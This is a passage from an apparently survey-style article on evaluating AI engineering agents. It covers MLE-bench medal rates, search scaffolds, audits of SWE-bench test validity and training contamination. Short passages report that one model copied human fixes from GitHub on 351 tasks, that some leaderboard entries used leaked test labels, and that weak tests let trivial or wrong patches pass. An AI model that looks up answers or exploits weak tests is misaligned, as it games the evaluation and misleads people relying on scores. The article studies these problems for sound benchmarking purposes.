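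Other differences put the agents at a disadvantage. Human competitors often had weeks or months instead of 24 hours, and they could learn from their scores on the public leaderboard. But they also had to keep up with rivals who were still improving, while an agent is compared with scores that stopped changing years ago.

Some of these differences help agents and others hurt them, so nobody can say how far the medal rate is from the one agents would have earned in the real contests. The medal rate is more useful for comparing agents with each other, because most of the differences affect all agents alike.

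### Percentiles and normalised scores

Even for that purpose, many researchers now prefer other measures. *AIRA_2* uses the percentile rank:

$$P = \frac{N - R}{N - 1} \times 100,$$

where $N$ is the number of entries on the leaderboard and $R$ is the agent's rank. First place scores 100 and last place 0. In the Tabular Playground contest, 115th place scores 90.1 and 116th scores 90.0, though only the first of these wins a medal. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports a similar figure, the average share of human competitors that the agent beats. The related benchmark MLE-Dojo has a score based on leaderboard position too, which *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses.

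The argument for percentiles is that medals discard most of the information about how well an agent performed. Ko and colleagues ran six versions of an agent three times on each of 17 competitions from MLE-bench Lite. No version won a medal in nine of the competitions, so the medal rate couldn't show any progress on them. The insult contest accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals.

The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. Five of the six versions used a small model to predict the output of candidate programs before running them. One of these, Pairwise, compared the candidates two at a time and kept the best, and another, Fusion, combined their ideas into a new program.

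| Version | Gold medals | Any medal | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 8 of 51 | 14 of 51 | 4 of 51 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 3 of 51 | 11 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 47.2 |

In eight-hour runs, Pairwise won more medals, but its valid submissions without a gold averaged only the 36th percentile, compared with the 46th for Fusion. Someone might choose Pairwise for an occasional excellent result or Fusion for a dependable one. In later 12-hour runs, however, the two were almost level, at 47.1 and 47.5. Averaging percentiles reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

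*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports both measures. For one agent on 14 competitions, the 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty from run to run, was 48.2% to 62.9% for the medal rate and 62.5 to 70.0 for the percentile. The second interval is about half as wide, although a point of percentile and a point of medal rate aren't equivalent.

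Percentiles can make a small improvement look large when many people on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. In a contest to write out English text as it would be spoken, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

Tam and colleagues avoid ranks, apart from using the gold threshold as a fixed point. Their gold-normalised score is

$$\text{GNS} = 100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{gold}} - s_0},$$

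where $s$ is the agent's score, $s_0$ the score of a submission that does nothing useful, and $s_{\text{gold}}$ the gold threshold. In the Tabular Playground contest, $s_0$ is 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The agent that reached 0.99489 gets a GNS of 99.3, and at 0.98696, where it had been stuck, it would have got 97.7. This is a fair picture of how close both models are to gold in accuracy, but it makes the work of getting from one to the other look trivial. When Tam and colleagues compared their own agent with AIDE on MLE-bench Lite, its GNS was only 1.4% higher, yet it won 16 medals to AIDE's 13.

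## How agents search for a solution, and what more attempts and time add

An agent that repairs software usually works on a single patch and submits it once its own tests pass. A Kaggle competition has no such stopping point, because predictions can almost always become slightly more accurate. An MLE-bench agent therefore has to keep choosing which of its earlier programs to improve, and these agents differ mainly in how they choose.

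### The repair loop

A repair agent can be simple. The scaffold mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line. The model reads the issue and writes a command, which the scaffold runs. The model then reads the output, along with everything before it, and writes the next command, until it submits a patch or runs out of time. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tests, Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline.

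On the Django login task, a run could go like this:

1. Search the project for `def authenticate` and print the file that contains it.
2. Write a short script that calls the function without a username, and confirm that it queries the database.
3. Edit the function.
4. Run the script again, then run the project's existing login tests.
5. If anything fails, read the error and go back to step 3. Otherwise, submit the patch.

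The agent can't see the hidden test for the new behaviour, but the project already contains tests for the old behaviour. If the agent had put the two new lines too early in the function, the email login test would have failed in step 4, and the agent could have moved the lines before submitting.

SWE-agent, which members of the SWE-bench team released in 2024, runs the same loop but has special commands for finding, viewing and editing code. Pi and OpenCode, two other scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested, also have separate tools for these jobs.

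Running the tests at the end seems to help. Across 5,778 runs by three models, agents that tested their code after the last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task, with scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. Part of the difference may be because agents that are making no progress never reach a final test. Failed runs were also longer, typically containing 1.6 to 2 times as much model-written text as successful ones. These agents seldom fail because they give up early, whereas GPT-4o often gave up early on MLE-bench in 2024.

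### AIDE's tree of programs

AIDE, the strongest scaffold in the first MLE-bench experiments, arranges its work as a tree. Each node is a complete program that prepares the data, trains a model and writes predictions. AIDE builds the tree as follows:

1. Draft: prompt the language model for several programs from scratch, run them, and record each one's validation score or error message.
2. Debug: if a program crashed, give the model the code and the error message, ask for a repaired version and add it to the tree below the original.
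3. Improve: if there is nothing to debug, take the working program with the best validation score, ask the model for a better version, run it and add it below its parent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time runs out or the tree reaches its maximum size, which Chan and colleagues set at 500 programs. Then submit the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

Suppose one draft uses decision trees and scores 0.95, and another uses a neural network and scores 0.93. AIDE will keep working on the decision trees as long as they score higher, and ignore the neural network even if a few changes would have raised its score to 0.99. Researchers call this greedy search, and it can get stuck on a program that no small change improves.

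### Other ways to choose the next program

ML-Master, released in 2025, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead, a method that also gives some attempts to branches it has hardly tried. *MLEvolve* uses a version of the same rule. Starting from the top of the tree, the agent repeatedly moves to the child $i$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(i) = Q_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N_i}},$$

where $Q_i$ is the average reward from earlier attempts in that branch, $N_i$ is the number of those attempts, and $N$ is the number for the parent. (The full formula also has a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An attempt earns −1 if it crashes or gives no score, 1 if it works, and 2 if it sets a new best score for its branch. The second term is large for branches with few attempts, and $c$ sets how much this counts.

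Suppose branch A has had 16 attempts with an average reward of 1.5, and branch B has had 4 with an average of 1.25. With $c = 1$, A's value is 1.94 and B's is 2.12, so the agent tries B, although A has done better so far. With $c = 0.3$, the values are 1.63 and 1.51, so it picks A. *MLEvolve* lowers $c$ during the run, so its agent explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. The agent also increasingly skips the tree and picks from a list of the best programs found so far.

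These branches now also share information. When one stops improving, *MLEvolve* shows the model the best programs from the others, and when the whole search stalls, it starts a new branch that combines their ideas. On the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the full agent won 18 medals, and a version with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search won 15. A difference of three competitions is only weak evidence that the modified search works better.

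Other agents evolve a population of programs. They pick good programs as parents, prompt the model to alter or combine them, and keep the best offspring. FM Agent and LoongFlow work this way, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). AIRA-dojo separates the search into two parts so that researchers can compare them. The search policy chooses which program to work on, and the operators, such as "debug" and "improve", determine how the model changes it. An agent may perform badly because its policy or its operators are weak, and a better policy helps little if the model's changes rarely improve the program.

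*ScienceFlow* saves the agent's whole workspace, including trained models, so the agent can return to an earlier point without repeating the work. In a contest to tell icebergs from ships in satellite images, one run had stopped making progress with neural networks. The agent restored an earlier workspace and trained decision trees on features that its saved networks had extracted, and the validation error eventually fell from 0.110 to 0.060. When the agent could not go back, its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite dropped from 80.3% to 66.7%, averaged over three runs.

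### Memory within and between competitions

A 24-hour run produces far more text than a model can usefully read at once. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how ML-Master 2.0 decides what to keep. While the agent works through a plan, it sees the full code, results and error messages. When it finishes the plan, a language model condenses them into a short summary, which might say that a larger image model made the decisive difference. At the end of the competition, the agent writes down general lessons for later competitions. In one competition, this method kept the model's input below about 70,000 tokens, when the full record would have exceeded 200,000.

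At the start of a new competition, the agent loads lessons from past competitions with similar descriptions. Zhu and colleagues collected these lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench. On MLE-bench Lite, the full agent won 16 medals, compared with 12 without the lessons from other competitions and 13 without the summaries, but each figure comes from one run.

*MLEvolve* also has a memory, but the agent uses it mostly within a single competition. The agent searches its record of earlier plans and errors before it writes a new plan or fixes a crash. It also starts with a prepared list of suitable models for each kind of task. Without these two aids, it won 15 medals on MLE-bench Lite instead of 18.

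Lessons from other competitions could reveal the solution to the current one. Excluding a competition by name doesn't exclude its later editions, whose winners may have reused the earlier winner's code. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues chose 12 target competitions and took lessons only from 148 others that the targets could not have influenced. With the scaffold unchanged, the lessons more than doubled the agent's average normalised score. Results improved on all 12 targets, and the improvement was statistically significant on 11. This is good evidence that the benefit of memory doesn't depend on leaked solutions, at least for this agent.

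### What several attempts add

All these methods try to get more from one attempt. The simplest alternative is to make several separate attempts, and pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ runs at a competition won a medal,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 16 runs and 3 successes,

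$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.19, \qquad \text{pass@}8 = 1 - \frac{1{,}287}{12{,}870} = 0.90.$$

An agent that usually fails at this competition would therefore very probably win a medal in at least one of eight attempts. Chan and colleagues averaged pass@k over all 75 competitions to get a figure for the whole benchmark. o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about o1-preview's rate with one.

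If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would win medals in 77% of them. Its actual rate only doubled, to less than half that figure, so its chances must have been very uneven across competitions. It could win medals in some fairly reliably, while in many others eight attempts were hardly better than one.

Pass@8 also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. MLE-bench's grader can, because it has the test answers, but an agent would have to choose by validation score and would sometimes choose wrongly. The same problem affects the 80.0% that *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports for the agent Praxist. That figure counts the highest-scoring official attempt at each competition, after excluding attempts that failed an integrity check, so it is closer to pass@k than to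 the result of a single submission.

### What more time and hardware add

Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and let AIDE build trees of up to 5,000 programs. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. At times its total fell because AIDE switched to a program with a better validation score but a worse test score.

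Six separate 24-hour attempts did better, at 17.0%. The comparison isn't fair, because they took 144 hours in total and the score assumes that the best attempt is always selected. Still, the result is what one would expect if a greedy search tends to get stuck and restarting it helps.

More recent agents seem to use extra time better. OpenAI's public leaderboard has two entries for the agent PiEvolve, which won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. The largest gain was in competitions of medium complexity, from 45.6% to 58.8%. Easy competitions, like those in MLE-bench Lite, leave less room for improvement. *ScienceFlow*'s agent had won medals in 77.3% of attempts there after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24.

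Extra hardware made no clear difference to GPT-4o in AIDE. Its medal rate was 9.1% without a graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% (standard error 2.0 points) with two. Chan and colleagues read several logs from runs with two processors and found no attempt to use the second. The agents also seldom considered how long their code would take, and some runs ended early because a command had overloaded the machine's memory or disk. The experiment therefore shows that this agent couldn't take advantage of better hardware, but other agents might. *ScienceFlow*, whose agent can use two processors at once, estimates that its medal rate of 70.2% would have been 63.6% with one. This estimate is based on records of which runs used two processors, and an agent limited to one might have won some of those medals another way.

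### How the medal rate rose

The best medal rate on OpenAI's leaderboard more than tripled in 16 months. The table leaves out two entries from February 2026 that had similar or higher rates and whose makers acknowledge using leaked test labels.

| Date | Agent | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
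| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |

OpenAI then paused new entries. Warlockee (2026) mentions a 24 April notice of the pause in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, a request to add his own agent's results. Jin and colleagues explain that the pause was meant to keep results fair and comparable. Later scores come from papers, including 65.3% for *MLEvolve* with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 hours and 70.2% for *ScienceFlow* in 24 hours.

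From one row of the table to the next, both the model and the scaffold change, and often the hours and hardware as well. A few other pairs of results come closer to changing one thing at a time:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours | 8.6% to 17.1% |
| Model: o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent, 24 hours | 22.4% to 30.2% |
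| Scaffold: OpenHands to AIDE | GPT-4o, 24 hours | 4.9% to 8.6% |
| Scaffold: AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 17.1% to 22.4% |
| Time: 12 to 24 hours | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% to 61.3% |
| Hardware: one to two graphics processors (estimate) | *ScienceFlow*'s agent, 24 hours | 63.6% to 70.2% |

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because entries on the leaderboard ran on different machines and developers may have changed a scaffold between entries. Still, they suggest that the model, the scaffold and the time each made a substantial difference. The gains can't be added up to explain the rise from 17% to 70%, because the size of each gain depends on the other conditions. For example, GPT-4o gained three points from 76 extra hours, while PiEvolve gained nine points from 12 extra hours.

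The Claude Code result casts doubt on whether a high score requires a specialised search method. In 2024, the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands won only about half as many medals as AIDE did with the same model. The two made valid submissions about equally often, so AIDE won more because its predictions were better. Two years later, the general-purpose Claude Code, at 73.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, won more medals than *ScienceFlow*'s specialised agent did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A strong model can apparently now do much of what AIDE was built to do, such as keeping track of its attempts and deciding what to try next. But hardware also helped, because Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on H100 processors, which are far more powerful than the standard A10, with up to eight experiments at a time.

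A specialised scaffold may still save money. Praxist, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cost $3,054 in model fees for all 75 competitions, compared with $38,370 for Claude Code. The two systems use differently priced models, so the scaffold accounts for only part of the saving.

### What the score measures

On software repair, Dan and colleagues ran every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so they could properly separate the effects of model and scaffold. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether runs solved or failed the task, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the remaining variance was not explained by any of these factors.

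A factor that shifts a success rate by a few points always explains a small share of the variance, so the figure of 0.3% does not mean that scaffolds are irrelevant. The same calculation for GPT-4o's three scaffolds on MLE-bench gives only about 2.4%, although the best of them won medals 11 times as often as the worst. Differences in score are easier to interpret. In the comparison that gave 0.3%, the choice among three competent scaffolds hardly affected the number of tasks solved by the two stronger models, but it mattered more for the weakest.

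The choice of scaffold could make a large difference to the number of tokens a model used. For each task it solved, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. But GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. Anyone who wants to know which scaffold uses fewer tokens therefore has to test them with the model they plan to use.

Dan and colleagues report each score for a system, which they define as a model, a scaffold and a setting for how much the model reasons. This is the right unit for someone choosing a tool, but it is harder to judge from these scores what the model itself can do. A low score may reflect a poor scaffold. Seven months after o1-preview's first results, R&D-Agent's developers put the same model in a different scaffold, and its medal rate rose from 17.1% to 22.4%. A high score shows only that the model can succeed with the help it had, which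 for ML-Master 2.0 included lessons from 407 earlier competitions.

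## When the tests and the correct answer disagree

A SWE-bench score counts the patches that pass the hidden tests, but those tests may fail a correct patch (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false pass). Dan and colleagues call a task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails.

Let $C$ be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct patch, $r$ the share on which the grader rejects a correct patch, and $w$ the share on which it accepts a wrong one. The resolve rate is then

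$$R = C - r + w.$$

The two errors partly cancel, so a resolve rate can look plausible even if many individual grades are wrong. As agents improve, they write fewer wrong patches and $w$ shrinks. An agent that got every task right would score only $1 - r$.

### How tests reject correct fixes

Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and its tool pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task pylint-4551 is based on an issue in which a user reports that the diagrams ignore type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. If an agent fixes the diagrams but gives its function another name, the test file stops with an import error and the agent fails the task.

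Tests can also check for behavior that the task doesn't describe. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy finds whole numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue in sympy-18199, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. The human-written pull request resolved this issue and two others. The hidden tests cover all three, but the agent sees only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue they were shown and then failed the tests for the other two.

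Sometimes the grading program is at fault. One SWE-Bench Pro task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Every correct patch had to update a configuration file that the hidden tests also changed. The grader could not apply its change on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure. Conflicts like this caused a combined 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to be marked as failures.

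### How tests accept wrong fixes

Another Flipt task requires a cache, a temporary store that saves a program from repeating slow work. The tests check only what happens when the cache runs into an error. An agent could therefore pass with a `setJSON` function that stores nothing and a `getJSON` function that never finds anything.

Other tests check the right behaviour on too few inputs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the charting library seaborn in which the code must fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test uses data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the resulting lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails whenever only one list has a missing value.

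A suitable test may exist but not be used for grading. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). In django-13279, an agent changed how Django encodes a visitor's session data, and its version didn't match the existing decoding function. A test of that function would have caught the mistake, but it was in a file that the pull request hadn't changed.

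### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had tests that covered more than the description, and 7 had other faults.

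These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The share of faulty tasks may well be higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362. It also chose tasks that a model had trouble passing, which works well for finding false rejections but poorly for finding false passes.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10%. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. OpenAI examined more tasks and judged a larger share of them faulty (59% rather than 35%), and both differences contribute to the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI, which published the lower estimate, still cites it but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

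If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. Yet Claude Opus 5 solves 97% in Vals AI's ranking, so it fails about 15 tasks and must pass at least 67 of the 82. Some of these passes could be sensible guesses, since `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads annotations. Others could come from memorized solutions, which OpenAI began to suspect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

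### How models scored 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues say that a professional engineer reviewed each of its problems, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of another audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

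An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which were the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

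But the best score on the same tasks had already reached 80.3%. Even a system that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

This is possible partly because agents can still pass many of the broken tasks. The 30% includes tasks whose tests check too little, which makes them easier. An agent can also guess an unstated requirement from the conventions in the surrounding code, or remember the human fix from training.

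Some agents looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied human solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of these, and the 114 it lost equal about 16% of the public tasks. They also describe a separate repaired version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose developers also blocked such leaks. One model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Copying on this scale could account for much of an 80% score, but OpenAI doesn't say how the model that scored 80.3% passed its tasks.

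### How many passing patches are wrong

In *SWE-Bench+* (October 2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues compared 251 passing patches by GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold with the human fixes. They judged 78 (31%) incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place, and blamed weak tests for letting them pass.

Their main result is that the agent's score drops from 12.47% to 3.97% when they remove 195 patches, but they removed only 78 of those because of weak tests. Another 82 had a solution in the issue or its comments, which Brand and Denain don't regard as a flaw, and 35 lacked a log confirming that they had passed. Some of the judgements are also questionable. In one Django task, the researchers count a patch as wrong because it reverses a dictionary's keys instead of the dictionary. Reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two versions should behave the same.

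Wang and colleagues more systematically tested 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's complete test suite, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests designed to pass on only one of the two patches, the agent's or the human's. In these tests, 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently from the human fix.

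A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 such patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it incorrectly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

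From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that the three agents' scores are about six percentage points too high. The estimate is cautious because it doesn't count the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If they all were, the share would be nearly 30%. In one undecided case, a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib could not be saved to a file because it was linked to a window on the screen. The agent's patch leaves the link empty when someone loads the chart again, and the human patch doesn't. The person who reported the issue didn't specify which behaviour they wanted.

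*UTBoost* also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of its authors reviewed each case where the agent's patch and the human one gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. They also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which had misread other text as test names. Together, the changes exposed 169 wrong patches and altered 11 of 45 leaderboard rankings, although the top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

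*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. A language model wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests missed. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading systems that had previously passed. The first-place system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth, and the new top score was 65.4%.

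| Study | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | 251, from one agent on the original SWE-bench | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents on SWE-bench Verified | about 11% (estimate) |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041, from 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified | 20% |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as correct. Adding tests can catch wrong patches that used to pass, but it can also cause correct patches to be rejected. The first version of the *SWE-ABS* tests required details specific to the human patch on 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers had to correct those tests.

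Even the paper's opening example is debatable. In django-10973, the request is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test rejects 25 patches because they don't convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The human patch does this, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords, so one could call the patches careless or the test unfair. Still, these studies establish that a substantial minority of passing patches had faults or unexplained differences that the original tests missed.

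### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI agents had flagged. The table counts each task under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
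| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files. Some scripts had run a project's entire test suite when only a few tests counted, which could make the grader run out of time or memory. Such a task needed repair even if it had usually been graded correctly.

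When a test required more than the instruction stated, Dan and colleagues added to the instruction rather than relaxing the test, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. The blind trials by a second engineer could then show whether the new text was sufficient.

One task, from Vuls, a program that looks for security problems, needed only a small repair to its instruction. The agent has to list the applications on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if it can't read the proper name. Two of the agents reported `Sample.app`, as the instruction seemed to require, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instruction says to remove `.app`. None of the earlier systems had solved the task, but all five systems that tried the new version did.

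This method can't repair a task if a test depends on how the human patch happened to be written, because explaining the requirement would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues removed such tasks. Because the engineers did not write new tests, Dan and colleagues also removed the tasks whose tests checked too little, except for one, to which they added a single check.

On the 642 remaining tasks, 11 systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%. The Hard split has 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores there range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though the split doesn't separate the top four systems. The researchers picked these tasks partly because models had failed them, so a low score mainly shows how a system compares with others, not how often it would fail at ordinary work.

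False rejections should now be rare, since the human patch passes the tests for every task and at least one of the tested systems solves each task. There is less evidence about false passes. An empty patch fails every task, but this shows only that the tests reject a patch that changes nothing. OpenAI's engineers had named tests that checked too little as the most common issue in about 69 of the original tasks, and Dan and colleagues removed only 33 for that reason. *SWE-ABS* also applied stronger tests to 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, and the resolve rates of 13 agents fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Some of the patches counted in the 99.4% may therefore be wrong.

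### Stalled scores and saturated benchmarks

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro leveled off partly because of faulty tasks, so the plateau did not by itself show that agents had reached the limit of their ability. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions and found that every earlier system had failed 18 of them. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solve 15 of the 27. The plateau on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. OpenAI found many faulty tasks behind it, but scores later rose to 97%, so agents can pass at least some of the faulty tests.

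Many faults in a benchmark become visible only when agents are good enough to run into them. If an agent can't find the right file, nobody learns that the tests would have rejected a correct change to it. Dan and colleagues had a language model review the failed runs of strong agents, and it flagged 39 tasks that had looked sound when another agent compared the instructions, tests and human patches. Benchmark makers therefore can't fix every fault before release and need to keep maintaining the benchmark as agents improve.

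In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. They did not find the 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer already present in the files, until scores had saturated. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version.

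They criticise the habit of replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores saturate, because it can still measure other things:

- **Cost:** two agents both scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run.
- **Scaffolds:** Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, yet the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another.
- **Self-assessment:** five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated runs, but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

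Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents that do well on the benchmark help people with the same kind of work. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. They took about 2.1 times as long without one, and this probably understates the benefit because five of the 25 solo sessions reached the three-hour limit. But the five participants also co-wrote the study, and the researchers didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct.

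Dan and colleagues suggest that developers can also run SWE-Bench Pro V2 after changing a product, since a failure on a task that all recent systems solve probably means that something has broken. These are good reasons to keep a saturated benchmark, but it can no longer show whether a company's next model is more capable than its last. For that purpose, OpenAI has called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

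## What models had already seen in training

The issues and fixes in SWE-bench had been public for months or years before the benchmark existed, and Kaggle hosts forums where winners explain how they won. Language models are trained on large collections of public text and code, so a model may have seen a task or its answer before being tested on it. This is called contamination, and it differs from leakage, in which an agent finds the answer while working on the task.

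### How answers get into training data

A model can learn the fix for a SWE-bench issue without seeing the benchmark. Code collected for training usually comes from a recent copy of each project, which normally still contains fixes that maintainers merged years earlier. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and found all 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the fixes. The collection's data ends in September 2023. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training data from 2024 or later.

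Models can also learn from issue discussions, copies of the benchmark and release notes. The hidden tests for the task django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning on this task that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

MLE-bench is exposed to contamination in another way, because the correct answers for most of its test sets are in Kaggle's public training data. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues showed the base model of GPT-4 the first few rows of the dataset for Kaggle's Titanic competition, and it correctly produced several more. They also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave up because the service kept blocking the model's output as recitation. The blocking only hints at contamination, since such a filter may also react to common code.

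### Reciting a fix, knowing the file and knowing the approach

How much memorization raises a score depends on what the model has memorized. A model that can reproduce a fix from memory may solve a task it couldn't otherwise. It can even pass an unfair test by using the memorized function name that the test requires.

Remembering which file to change saves an agent some searching, but it helps less than remembering the fix, which the agent still has to write. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that over 80% of SWE-bench Verified tasks need changes to only one file, and reports that GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. Claude 2 solved under 5% of the original SWE-bench tasks even when it was given the right files, so knowing the file doesn't help a weak model much. A strong agent would often have found the file anyway.

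Knowing a general approach may not be contamination. A model may have read that ensembles of decision trees work well on tables of data, but human engineers learn such things by reading too. Chan and colleagues define contamination as artificially inflated performance that doesn't carry over to new problems. General advice does carry over, unlike the peculiar trick that won one contest.

### Getting models to recite

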